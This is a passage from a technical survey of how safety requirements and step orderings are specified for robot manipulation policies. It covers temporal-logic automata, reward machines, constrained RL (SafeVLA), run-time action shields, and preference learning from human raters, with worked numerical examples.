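The left side adds the scores of the two acceptable rollouts, and the right side adds the scores of the two unacceptable ones. Because the totals are equal, the acceptable rollouts can't both score higher than the unacceptable ones, whatever rewards the designer picks, even if the second wipe is discounted.

The problem disappears if the state also records which cloth the robot used first. More generally, *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) explains that the limits found by Abel and colleagues apply to rewards that are Markov in the environment's own state space. Many prerequisites cause no difficulty even under that restriction. For finite environments, Abel and colleagues give efficient algorithms that find a suitable Markov reward or establish that none exists.

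A reward could depend on the whole history instead, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with rollout length, so designers need a compact record of the parts that matter.

### Learning the order from shuffled demonstrations

One option is to train a neural network to keep that record. RoboLongR's reward model has a recurrent memory, which carries information forward from earlier images. The researchers cut successful demonstrations into segments and made extra copies with two neighbouring segments swapped. In a swapped copy, the robot might open a drawer, close it and then place the object. The model learns to predict normal progress up to the swap and zero progress after it.

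The researchers tested policies on 18 simulated tasks that were not in the reward model's training data. Policies trained with the model's reward succeeded in 31.8% of attempts on average, compared with 22.6% for the best alternative and 7.8% for imitation alone. On four real-robot tasks, the success rate was 57.5%, compared with 25% for the comparison method.

These figures measure success, so they don't show how often the robots skipped a prerequisite. The method also has other parts, including a correction that lowers the reward after repeated high-scoring failures. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that giving every swap a zero score can penalise valid alternative orders. If either of two cups can go in the drawer first, but every demonstrator started with the red one, the model may learn to treat the other order as a mistake.

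### A rule and its automaton

Engineers can also write the required order in temporal logic, as *SafeManip* does. LTLf, the finite-trace version of this logic, applies to sequences that end, such as rollouts. A trace lists which basic statements are true at each step. For the jar, the statements "lifted" and "closed" are enough.

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G p (always) | p is true at every step |
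| F p (eventually) | p is true at some step |
| p U q (strong until) | q becomes true at some step, and p is true at every step before it |
| p W q (weak until) | Either p U q holds, or p is true for the whole rollout |

The jar rule is "not lifted, weak-until closed", or (¬lifted) W closed. *MANIGUARD* uses a rule of this form to check its jar tasks.

Software can convert the formula into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that moves between them as it reads the trace. This one needs three states. It starts in Waiting, and each new step of the trace determines the next state:

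| Current state | If the jar is closed | If it is open and not lifted | If it is open and lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Released | Waiting | Violated |
| Released | Released | Released | Released |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

Here is the automaton's state after each step of two short rollouts:

| Step | Compliant rollout | Automaton | Violating rollout | Automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
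| 1 | On the table, open | Waiting | On the table, open | Waiting |
| 2 | On the table, closed | Released | Lifted, open | Violated |
| 3 | Lifted, closed | Released | Lifted, closed | Violated |

At step 3, the jar is lifted and closed in both rollouts, but the automaton is in different states. If engineers add the automaton's state to the robot's state, the two situations become distinct, and an ordinary Markov reward can differ between them, for example by subtracting 1 when the automaton enters Violated. The automaton's state records the relevant history in one variable with three possible values, however long the rollout, and each additional rule of this kind adds one more variable.

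The policy may also need these values as inputs. A robot can see from the lid whether it still has to close the jar, but it can't see whether it has already rinsed a cup that looks clean.

### Why an idle robot passes

If the robot never touches the jar, the automaton stays in Waiting for the whole rollout, and the verdict depends on whether the engineers chose a strong or weak "until" operator.

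| Rollout | Weak until | Strong until |
|---|---|---|
| Closes the jar, then lifts it | Pass | Pass |
| Lifts the jar, then closes it | Fail | Fail |
| Does nothing | Pass | Fail |

Weak until forbids lifting an open jar but doesn't require the robot to close it. Strong until also requires the robot to close the jar, so it mixes two kinds of failure. An idle robot violates strong until without doing anything dangerous, and the success predicate already records that it didn't do the job.

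The weak and strong rules also differ in when a monitor can report a violation. It can report a violation of the weak rule at the step where it happens, because nothing the robot does later can undo it. It can't report that an idle robot has broken the strong rule until the rollout ends, because the robot could still close the jar at the next step. A monitor can report violations of all the safety rules in *MANIGUARD* immediately.

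### Paying for steps in the right order

Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018. A reward machine is an automaton that changes state as the robot completes parts of the task, and each change can carry a reward.

For the coffee can with a bottle on top, the machine could begin in the state Blocked. Setting the bottle on the table changes the state to Clear, and then moving the can onto the plate earns a reward of 1. If the can moves while the state is Blocked, the machine enters Failed, where nothing earns a reward. With the numbers from the earlier example, the value of letting the bottle fall drops from 0.82 to zero, while the safe route is still worth 0.57.

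The designer could also add a reward of 0.2 for reaching Clear, so that the robot gets some feedback before it completes the task. The robot can't collect this bonus twice, because the machine never returns to Blocked. Unlike potential-based shaping, the machine is designed to change which policy is best.

Someone still has to supply the reward machine. *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) infers reward machines from visual demonstrations, uses them to guide reinforcement learning, and reports that the method works on a set of vision-based manipulation tasks. But demonstrations show only the order people followed, not whether that order was necessary. An inferred machine could therefore require something the demonstrators did only out of habit, or omit a precaution they never had reason to take.

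### A limit on expected cost

A reward machine still combines the task and the precaution into one reward. A constrained Markov decision process keeps them apart. The robot maximises its expected return while its expected total cost stays within a limit:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ b

J_r is the expected return, J_c is the expected cost and b is the limit. An automaton can define the cost, for instance by setting it to 1 when the automaton enters the Violated state.

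Many algorithms solve this with a Lagrangian, which turns the limit into an adjustable price:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − b)

Training adjusts the policy to raise L. The multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost, and it changes according to how far the policy is from the limit:

new λ = max(0, λ + η(J_c(π) − b))

η is a step size. If the robot exceeds the limit, the price goes up. If the robot stays below it, the price comes down.

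In the coffee-can example without discounting, the direct route has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, while the safe route has a reward of 0.81 and no cost. The direct route is therefore better only while λ is below 0.19. Suppose the limit is 0.2, the step size is 0.1, and the policy switches fully to the better route in each round of training.

| Round | λ | Better route | Cost | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
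| 1 | 0 | Direct | 1 | +0.08 |
| 2 | 0.08 | Direct | 1 | +0.08 |
| 3 | 0.16 | Direct | 1 | +0.08 |
| 4 | 0.24 | Safe | 0 | −0.02 |
| 5 | 0.22 | Safe | 0 | −0.02 |
| 6 | 0.20 | Safe | 0 | −0.02 |
| 7 | 0.18 | Direct | 1 | +0.08 |
| 8 | 0.26 | Safe | 0 | −0.02 |

The designers do not have to guess the right penalty, because λ settles around 0.19 by itself. From round 8 on, the policy takes the direct route in one round out of five, so the average cost is exactly 0.2.

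A limit on the average can still permit failures in individual rollouts. In this example, the best policy within the limit lets the bottle fall in 20% of rollouts, because that raises the expected return from 0.81 to about 0.85.

A limit of zero would rule this out in principle. Costs can't be negative, so an average of zero means that violations essentially never happen. But λ can then only rise. If even the careful route had a 1% chance of an accident, the robot would do best to stay still once λ exceeded 81.

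### SafeVLA

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, applied this method to VLA models. Their simulated robot moves through homes and has to find an object, pick one up, or do both. The researchers defined five kinds of hazard:

- Corners, where the robot gets stuck or collides repeatedly.
- Blind spots, where it hits something it saw earlier but can no longer see.
- Fragile collections, where it damages objects near its target.
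- Critical points, where it makes a precariously placed object fall, such as a knife on the edge of a table.
- Dangerous equipment, such as a lit stove, which it must not touch.

Zhang and colleagues started from a policy trained by imitation and continued with reinforcement learning under a limit on safety cost. Each violation adds 1 to that cost, and a violation that unfolds over several steps is counted once, at the last of them. They set the limit at 20% of the cost reached by FLaRe, a method that trains for task success alone. They also tested a version of FLaRe that subtracts the safety cost, multiplied by a fixed weight, from the reward.

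| Task | FLaRe: success, cost | FLaRe with fixed penalty: success, cost | SafeVLA: success, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2%, 12.4 | 75.0%, 4.8 | 86.5%, 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2%, 7.1 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 92.8%, 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5%, 43.4 | 45.0%, 18.2 | 63.7%, 8.1 |

SafeVLA's total safety cost over the three tasks was about 84% lower than FLaRe's, and its success rate was slightly higher on each. Making a robot safer therefore doesn't always make it less successful. In a separate comparison, the adaptive multiplier produced more successes than any fixed penalty that met the same limit.

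The training scenes mattered as much as the algorithm. When the researchers trained the robot in simple one-room scenes without the special hazards, its cost on the object-finding task rose from 1.9 to 5.0, and its success rate fell from 86.5% to 64.5%. A constraint has little effect on training if the robot rarely encounters the situations it covers.

The remaining costs are averages. A mean of 1.9 could come from about two violations in every rollout or from 19 violations in one rollout out of ten, and the limit does not distinguish between them. In practice SafeVLA did remove the worst cases, though the constraint did not guarantee this. In the distribution Zhang and colleagues published, no rollout had a cost above 10, and the highest cost was about one thirty-fifth of FLaRe's highest.

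SafeVLA also didn't test rules like "close the jar before lifting it". Its hazards mostly concern collisions and damage. A cost from the jar automaton would fit the same mathematics, but these results don't show that a robot would learn to close the jar first.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that limits on expected cost often leave some violations or make the robot too cautious. Its method estimates the region in which the robot can still stay safe, pursues the task inside that region, and switches to recovery near the edge. Across five benchmarks, the paper reports 57% lower cost than SafeVLA and a success rate 0.13 higher. The safety scores come from a vision-language model that follows a written rubric, so they could have errors like those of the visual reward models.

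### Blocking an action before the robot takes it

Training can make violations rare, but a trained policy doesn't check its actions against the rule when it runs. *VLSA* (2025) makes this criticism of SafeVLA. One alternative is to add such a check.

*SafeDec* (Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, 2025) does this for navigation policies that choose from a short list of movements. At each step, a simple model of the robot's motion predicts where each movement would lead. The hard version gives zero probability to any movement that would break a rule, while the soft version only makes such movements less likely. One of the rules has the same form as the jar rule: the robot must stay out of one region until it has reached another.

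| Method | Rollouts that obeyed the ordering rule | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 71–76% | 80–81.5% |
| Soft | 89–95% | 75–79.5% |
| Hard | 100% | 70.5–73% |

The ranges cover three policies. Adding the hard version to SafeVLA's policy cut the safety cost on two kinds of hazard from 0.205 to 0.015, while success fell from 86.5% to 82.0%. Training and run-time checks can therefore complement each other.

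Manipulation is a harder case. Kapoor and colleagues assume that the robot knows its position and can predict its next one. A wheeled robot can do this much more easily than a robot arm can predict whether a bottle will tip when the can underneath it moves. Blocking actions also can't supply a missing skill. If the check prevents the robot from lifting an open jar and the policy never learned to close one, the robot can't continue the task.

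A planner can supply the missing step. *STeP* (Torshizi, Singh et al., 2026) writes each task's requirements in temporal logic, enforces and monitors them during manipulation, and replans when something goes wrong. It reached 80% safe success on 49 combinations of task and constraint. In real tabletop tasks, it raised safe success by up to 45 percentage points over a similar system without the written requirements.

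### How far the robot missed each requirement

The jar automaton outputs yes or no. Signal temporal logic (STL), which *SafeDec* and *STeP* use, applies the same ideas to measured quantities such as distance and force. It also gives each requirement a robustness score, which is positive if the robot met the requirement and negative if it didn't. The size of the score is the margin by which the robot met or missed the requirement.

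If the contact force must stay below 140 newtons, for example, the score at each step is 140 minus the force. The score for "always" is the lowest value over the period, and the score for several requirements joined by "and" is the lowest of their scores. A requirement on the order of steps can also be scored by its margin. Suppose the jar must stay within 1 centimetre of the table until it is closed. A robot that raises it 3 centimetres and then closes it scores −2 centimetres, while one that carries it open at a height of 30 centimetres scores −29 centimetres.

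*SPECOLA* (Mensah and Kress-Gazit, 2026) presents a tool that calculates these scores while a policy runs in a simulator. The tool finds the quantities the simulator can output, such as positions, forces and joint angles, and lets engineers write rules about them.

In one case study, a robot with two arms has to stack three bowls and return its arms to their starting positions. The benchmark gives 100 points if the robot completes the whole task, 15 if any two bowls are stacked upright and the gripper is open, and zero otherwise. The policy π0.5 succeeded in 19 of 25 attempts, and each of its six failures scored 15.

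Mensah and Kress-Gazit scored the task's six requirements separately. In one failure, the bowls were properly stacked but the arms hadn't returned. In another, the arms had returned but the bowls had tipped over. The other four failures involved both the bowls and the arms. A short scripted movement at the end might fix the first failure but wouldn't fix the second, and the benchmark score of 15 doesn't distinguish between the two.

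The margins also reveal fragile successes. The OpenVLA-OFT policy passed the test for putting two mugs on two plates in 47 rollouts. When the researchers let each of these run for one more second, the goal held throughout that second in only 16. In one rollout, the gripper was still holding a mug when the test recorded a success, and the robot then picked the mug up again.

SPECOLA evaluates policies but doesn't train them. If engineers used its scores as a reward, a robot might give up speed or success for wider margins than anyone needs. Combining scores also requires care, because the lowest of several numbers means little when one is in millimetres and another in newtons.

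### What the rules leave out

All these methods cover only the rules that somebody wrote. A robot with a perfect jar monitor can still knock a glass off the table if no rule mentions the glass. *MANIGUARD* notes that a safe verdict means only that the rollout broke none of the encoded rules, so the behaviour may still have been unsafe in other respects.

A rule also works only if the robot can check the statements in it. The monitor in *MANIGUARD* reads the jar's hinge angle from the simulator's records, which don't exist for a physical jar.

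Automata can make sensing errors worse because they store them. Suppose a camera system wrongly reports an open jar as closed in 1% of frames, independently. Over 200 frames, the chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%, and a single error permanently moves the automaton to Released. Requiring three "closed" readings in a row would reduce the chance to about 0.02%. But real errors tend to come in runs, such as when a hand covers the lid, so the improvement would be smaller.

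Safety rules can also encourage inaction, because an idle robot stays within every safety limit. Maximising reward within those limits counters this only if training finds a safe way to finish the task. Otherwise, the best permitted policy may be to do nothing.

Kim and colleagues list weak formal support for contact-rich, long-horizon manipulation among the field's main gaps. The strongest results here are consistent with that assessment, since SafeDec's perfect record comes from navigation and holds only as far as the motion model is accurate.

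### Correcting a rule

The main reply to these objections is that people can read an explicit rule, find its faults and change it. For example, in another of Mensah and Kress-Gazit's case studies, a robot has to turn on a stove and put a pot on it. Their first rule limited every contact force on the robot to 140 newtons, following a technical specification for robots that work near people. Of OpenVLA-OFT's 49 successes, 42 broke the rule, as did 47 of π0.5's 50, in every case while the robot was pressing the stove's button.

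Most of these violations were brief pushes, which counted the same as long, hard ones under the original rule. The researchers therefore wrote a new rule requiring the force to stay below 280 newtons and, whenever it exceeds 140, to drop back within half a second. Only 15 of OpenVLA-OFT's successes and 12 of π0.5's violated the new rule. Because the thresholds are explicit, others can dispute them directly.

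The jar rule has a loophole. Once the jar has been closed, the automaton stays in Released, so a robot could close the jar, open it again and carry it away open without breaking the rule. A stricter rule, G(lifted → closed), would require the jar to be closed whenever it is off the table. This rule needs no memory, so a Markov reward could express it directly. But it would also forbid the robot to open the jar in its hand and pour something out, so the right choice depends on what the jar is for.

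Engineers usually have to find loopholes in a learned reward by looking at what policies do. Luo and colleagues needed labelled rollouts to discover that Robometer hardly distinguished one drawer from another. A written rule lets engineers add a missing requirement without retraining the policy, as SafeDec does, but someone must first notice that the requirement is missing.

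## Can human feedback supply the requirements that a score omits?

People usually object when they see a robot knock a bottle off a coffee can, even if they would not have thought to write a rule about bottles. Preference learning uses such reactions as training data. Raters compare rollouts, or parts of them, and training makes the policy more likely to behave in the ways they preferred.

### From comparisons to a reward

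The usual method is the one Christiano and colleagues used in 2017. Their formula for predicting raters' choices, the Bradley–Terry model, depends only on the difference between the two rollouts' total rewards, R(A) and R(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

Training minimises −log P for the choices that raters actually made.

Suppose rollout A moves the bottle first and gets the can onto the plate in 35 steps, while rollout B lets the bottle fall and takes 20 steps. If the network initially outputs the discounted success score, R(A) is 0.70 and R(B) is 0.82, so it predicts a 47% chance that a rater will prefer A. When a rater chooses A, training raises R(A) and lowers R(B). If raters choose A in nine out of ten such comparisons, the best fit makes R(A) larger than R(B) by ln 9 ≈ 2.2.

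That number reflects how consistently raters chose A and is a poor measure of how much they cared. If nine out of ten also preferred a smooth movement to a jerky one, the smooth one would get the same 2.2. The two rollouts also differ in speed, so the network might learn to reward slowness. Raters would have to see a robot knock the bottle over slowly to correct that.

### Preferences without people

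An early application to VLA models used no human raters. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, had a vision-language model split each task into stages and a language model write a cost function for each stage. They then scored every rollout:

score = λ₁ × log-likelihood under the policy + λ₂ × exp(−C₁) × … × exp(−Cₛ) + λ₃ × success

C₁ to Cₛ are the costs of the stages, success is 1 or 0, and the λs are weights. For each task, they paired the highest-scoring rollouts with the lowest-scoring ones. They then trained OpenVLA, without a separate reward network, to make the better rollout in each pair more likely.

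The paper multiplies the stage terms to capture how later stages depend on earlier ones. But a product of exponentials equals the exponential of the summed costs, so swapping the costs of two stages leaves the score unchanged. Any sensitivity to order has to come from the cost functions.

By changing the cost thresholds, the researchers trained separate versions for safety, speed and task completion.

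| Version | Collisions, real robot | Success, real robot | Collisions, simulation | Success, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53.3% | 34.6% | 66.5% | 27.5% |
| Safety | 29.8% | 54.3% | 46.0% | 37.0% |
| Speed | 58.5% | 51.7% | 57.5% | 38.5% |
| Task completion | 38.6% | 58.5% | 59.5% | 42.5% |

The paper's headline figure, a 37% reduction in collisions, averages the relative reductions on the real robot (44%) and in simulation (31%). Training for task completion alone produced more than half of the real-robot reduction and about a third of the simulation reduction, so some of the safety gain probably came from greater skill.

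GRAPE shows that ranked rollouts can make a VLA model safer. But the safety requirement came from code that a language model wrote, and this code can leave out a precaution just as a hand-written reward can.

### Teaching a preferred order

In *RoDiF*, Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026) used preferences to change the order in which simulated robots did things. They fine-tuned diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing random noise. For each task, they chose one behaviour as preferred and paired rollouts that showed it with rollouts that didn't. They then reversed some of the labels to imitate careless raters.

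| Task | Preferred behaviour | Before training | Correct labels | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking | Red, then blue, then green | 26% | 52% | 43% | 41% |
| Sorting | Red, then blue | 23% | 38% | 34% | 33% |
| Avoiding obstacles | Pass on the left | 20% | 88% | 86% | 84% |

The figures are the percentages of rollouts that showed the preferred behaviour. The training loss allows the policy to contradict a set fraction of the comparisons, which limits the damage from wrong labels. In the obstacle task, the success rate of SimPO, a competing method, fell from 43% to 10% when a fifth of the labels were wrong.

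Preferences can partly teach an order of steps, but even with perfect labels, the robot deviated from the preferred stacking order in about half of its rollouts. That would be a poor result if the order were a safety prerequisite.

The method must also assign credit to individual steps. Vatsa and colleagues assume that if a person prefers one rollout, each of its steps is probably better than the corresponding step in the other. If the robot moves the bottle first but bumps the plate in the preferred rollout, training reinforces the bump too. Many varied comparisons can cancel out this error, but only if bumps are about equally common in the preferred and rejected rollouts.

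### Taking over the controls

A person can also stop the robot and take over, which shows roughly when it went wrong. In *MEReQ* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024), a robot arm pushes a wine bottle to a target. The original policy may push at any height, but a high push can knock the bottle over. The person takes over whenever the robot isn't aiming for the bottom.

MEReQ assumes that the original policy's reward is mostly right and learns only what is missing:

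person's reward = original reward + θ × features

The features include the tool's height above the table. If the person keeps the tool lower than the robot does, training increases the penalty for high positions, then updates the policy in simulation. This repeats until the person controls the robot less than 5% of the time.

In the bottle task, MEReQ needed 423 time steps of human control on average. A method that inferred the whole reward needed 564 when it started from the original policy and 879 when it started from a random one. Each average comes from only three trials.

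MEReQ could learn that height mattered because the researchers had included it among the features they supplied by hand. Without that feature, the method would have had to attribute the takeovers to something else, such as acceleration. MEReQ also treats most of the robot's uninterrupted movement as good enough, so a mistake that the person fails to notice counts as approved behaviour.

Several methods from 2026 use takeovers to improve robots' success rates:

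- *ROVE* (2026) raised a humanoid's success from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster. Simply imitating the takeovers, with a method called HG-DAgger, left the robot hesitant and less successful than before.
- *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) uses a progress model to look for the poor movements that led up to each takeover. Over five real-robot tasks, it averaged 82.5% success, compared with 58% for HIL-SERL. People also had to intervene less, 32.3% compared with 47.1%.
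- *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation* (2026) reached 83.8% success with human corrections, compared with 66.3% for DAgger.

These success rates don't show whether the robots learned any requirement that the success test omits. *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation*, for example, describes an earlier trial in which a different version of the method made the robot touch the table unintentionally while placing beads. The intervention rate is more informative because it can reflect anything the supervisor dislikes, including a careless movement in a successful rollout. But it also falls when the supervisor stops paying attention.

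### Treating the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from a reward that somebody has already written. They treat it as evidence about what the designer wanted, on the assumption that the designer chose a reward that worked well in the training environment:

P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β × intended value of the resulting behaviour in training)

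A large β means that the designer is good at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible intended reward.

In their example, a designer rewards a robot for reaching a target and for taking dirt paths rather than grass. The training maps contain no lava, so a reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behaviour there. The written reward therefore provides no evidence about whether the designer wants the robot to avoid lava. When lava appears in a new map, the robot considers many rewards the designer might have intended and picks the route that does best under the worst of them, which usually means going around the lava.

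The same reasoning could protect the bottle on the coffee can. Suppose the training scenes never included a fallen bottle, so its value could be −1, 0 or +1. A robot that plans for the worst case would take the safe route, which is worth 0.81, because the direct route could be worth 0. Uncertainty alone would not protect the bottle, because the three values average to zero and a robot that used the average would still prefer the direct route, 1 to 0.81.

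Too much caution can stop the robot from acting at all. If the training scenes also never included a bottle standing on the table, the worst case for the safe route is 0.81 − 0.81 = 0, no better than doing nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold, and suggest that it ask the designer. Their experiments used small grid maps and rewards that were weighted sums of features.

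A follow-up, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), lets designers write a separate reward for each training environment and infers one intended reward from all of them. A designer could then write a reward for a scene with the stacked bottle, but would first have to think of including that scene.

### What raters never see

Raters can judge only what they can see, which is why they mistook the robot hand's apparent grasp of an object for a real one. Video also doesn't show how hard a gripper squeezes or how much strain it puts on a hinge.

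Some hazards may never appear in the comparisons. If a hazard occurs in one rollout out of 1,000, a set of 100 comparisons, each between two new rollouts, has an 82% chance of not including it. Safe behaviour may also be missing. When Luo and colleagues tested robots on tasks that required clearing a hazard first, only 3.8% of rollouts were safe successes. In about 93% of random pairs from those tasks, neither rollout would be a safe success, so the rater would have no good option to choose.

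Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) offer a partial solution in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*. A person first drives a car inside a learned simulator and deliberately visits unsafe states, such as driving on the grass or hitting other cars. Raters then compare short segments of these drives. The simulator's training data must include some failures, but these can be mild. For a robot arm, the researchers suggest dropping plastic cups instead of porcelain ones.

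### Random mistakes and shared mistakes

Random labelling mistakes weaken a learned preference but don't reverse it unless more than half the labels are wrong. If everyone prefers the safe rollout but 30% of the labels are flipped at random, the best-fitting reward difference is ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, which still favours the safe rollout.

Real labels can be worse than that. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that human labels contradicted the programmed reward in 60% and 55% of comparisons on two datasets of a robot hand handling a pen. The paper treats these disagreements as noise, but the raters may have cared about something the programmed reward left out, in which case their labels may be the better guide. Human labels aren't always so far from a programmed reward. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement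 Learning* (2026), policies trained on human labels scored 75.5 on average, compared with 78.6 for those trained on scripted labels.

Mistakes that raters share are harder to correct. If the can hides the bottle from the camera, every rater may miss the fall, and more labels won't help. Robustness tests often simulate simpler errors. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026), for instance, randomly reversed some labels and removed others. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead tied the errors to features of the behaviour, and existing methods had difficulty detecting them.

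Raters may also disagree for good reasons. If three in ten object when a robot brushes against a glass, and the other seven prefer that movement because it is faster, a single reward model learns to favour it. *PrefMoE* learns several reward models and combines them to represent such differences, but developers still have to decide whether a cautious minority should prevail.

### Asking for reasons

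Shorter segments narrow down which movement a rater disliked, and a stated reason can narrow it further. Kazantzidis and colleagues ask raters whether each segment is safe. If only one is, it gets a label of 1. If both are safe and the rater prefers one for another reason, such as speed, it gets 0.75. The training loss is:

−[label × log P + (1 − label) × log(1 − P)]

The best-fitting reward difference is ln 3 ≈ 1.1 for a label of 0.75, but for a label of 1, a larger difference always fits better. Safety can therefore outweigh speed even when raters are equally consistent about both, which helps with the earlier problem that consistency is weak evidence of importance.

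In the simulated driving experiments, users' stated reasons made the car safer in the respects they named, but sometimes worsened its performance or another aspect of safety. When both segments are unsafe, the simplest version assigns each 0.5, so a light scrape and a serious crash count the same. A fuller version ranks the reasons by severity and uses the most serious one.

Language can also clarify what a demonstration was meant to teach. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2026) point out that demonstrations show how to do a task but not what matters about it. A person who moves a bottle before lifting a can might be protecting the bottle or just clearing space for their hand, and a one-sentence explanation could settle which.

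Giving this feedback takes people's time. *Reducing Oracle Feedback* uses a vision-language model to label the comparisons the model is confident about and requests outside labels only for the uncertain ones, which cuts those requests by up to 80%. But if the model is confidently wrong about a hazard, as visual reward models can be, no person checks its label.

### Less likely, but still possible

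GRAPE and RoDiF both penalise the policy for moving too far from its starting point, so in theory the exp(reward/β) multiplier from the drawer experiments applies here too. Suppose a robot initially lets the bottle fall in 70% of rollouts, and the learned reward is 2.2 higher for the safe route. The bottle still falls in 21% of rollouts with β = 1, and in 3% with β = 0.5. A smaller β reduces the rate further, but never to zero, and it also amplifies any errors in the learned reward.

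Kim and colleagues argue that alignment counts as evidence of safety only when researchers tie it explicitly to an outcome such as reduced hazards. GRAPE's collision rates meet that standard, although its safety version still had a collision rate of about 30% on the real robot. A developer who can't accept any falls would also need a hard constraint, and could use raters' objections to identify which constraints to write.
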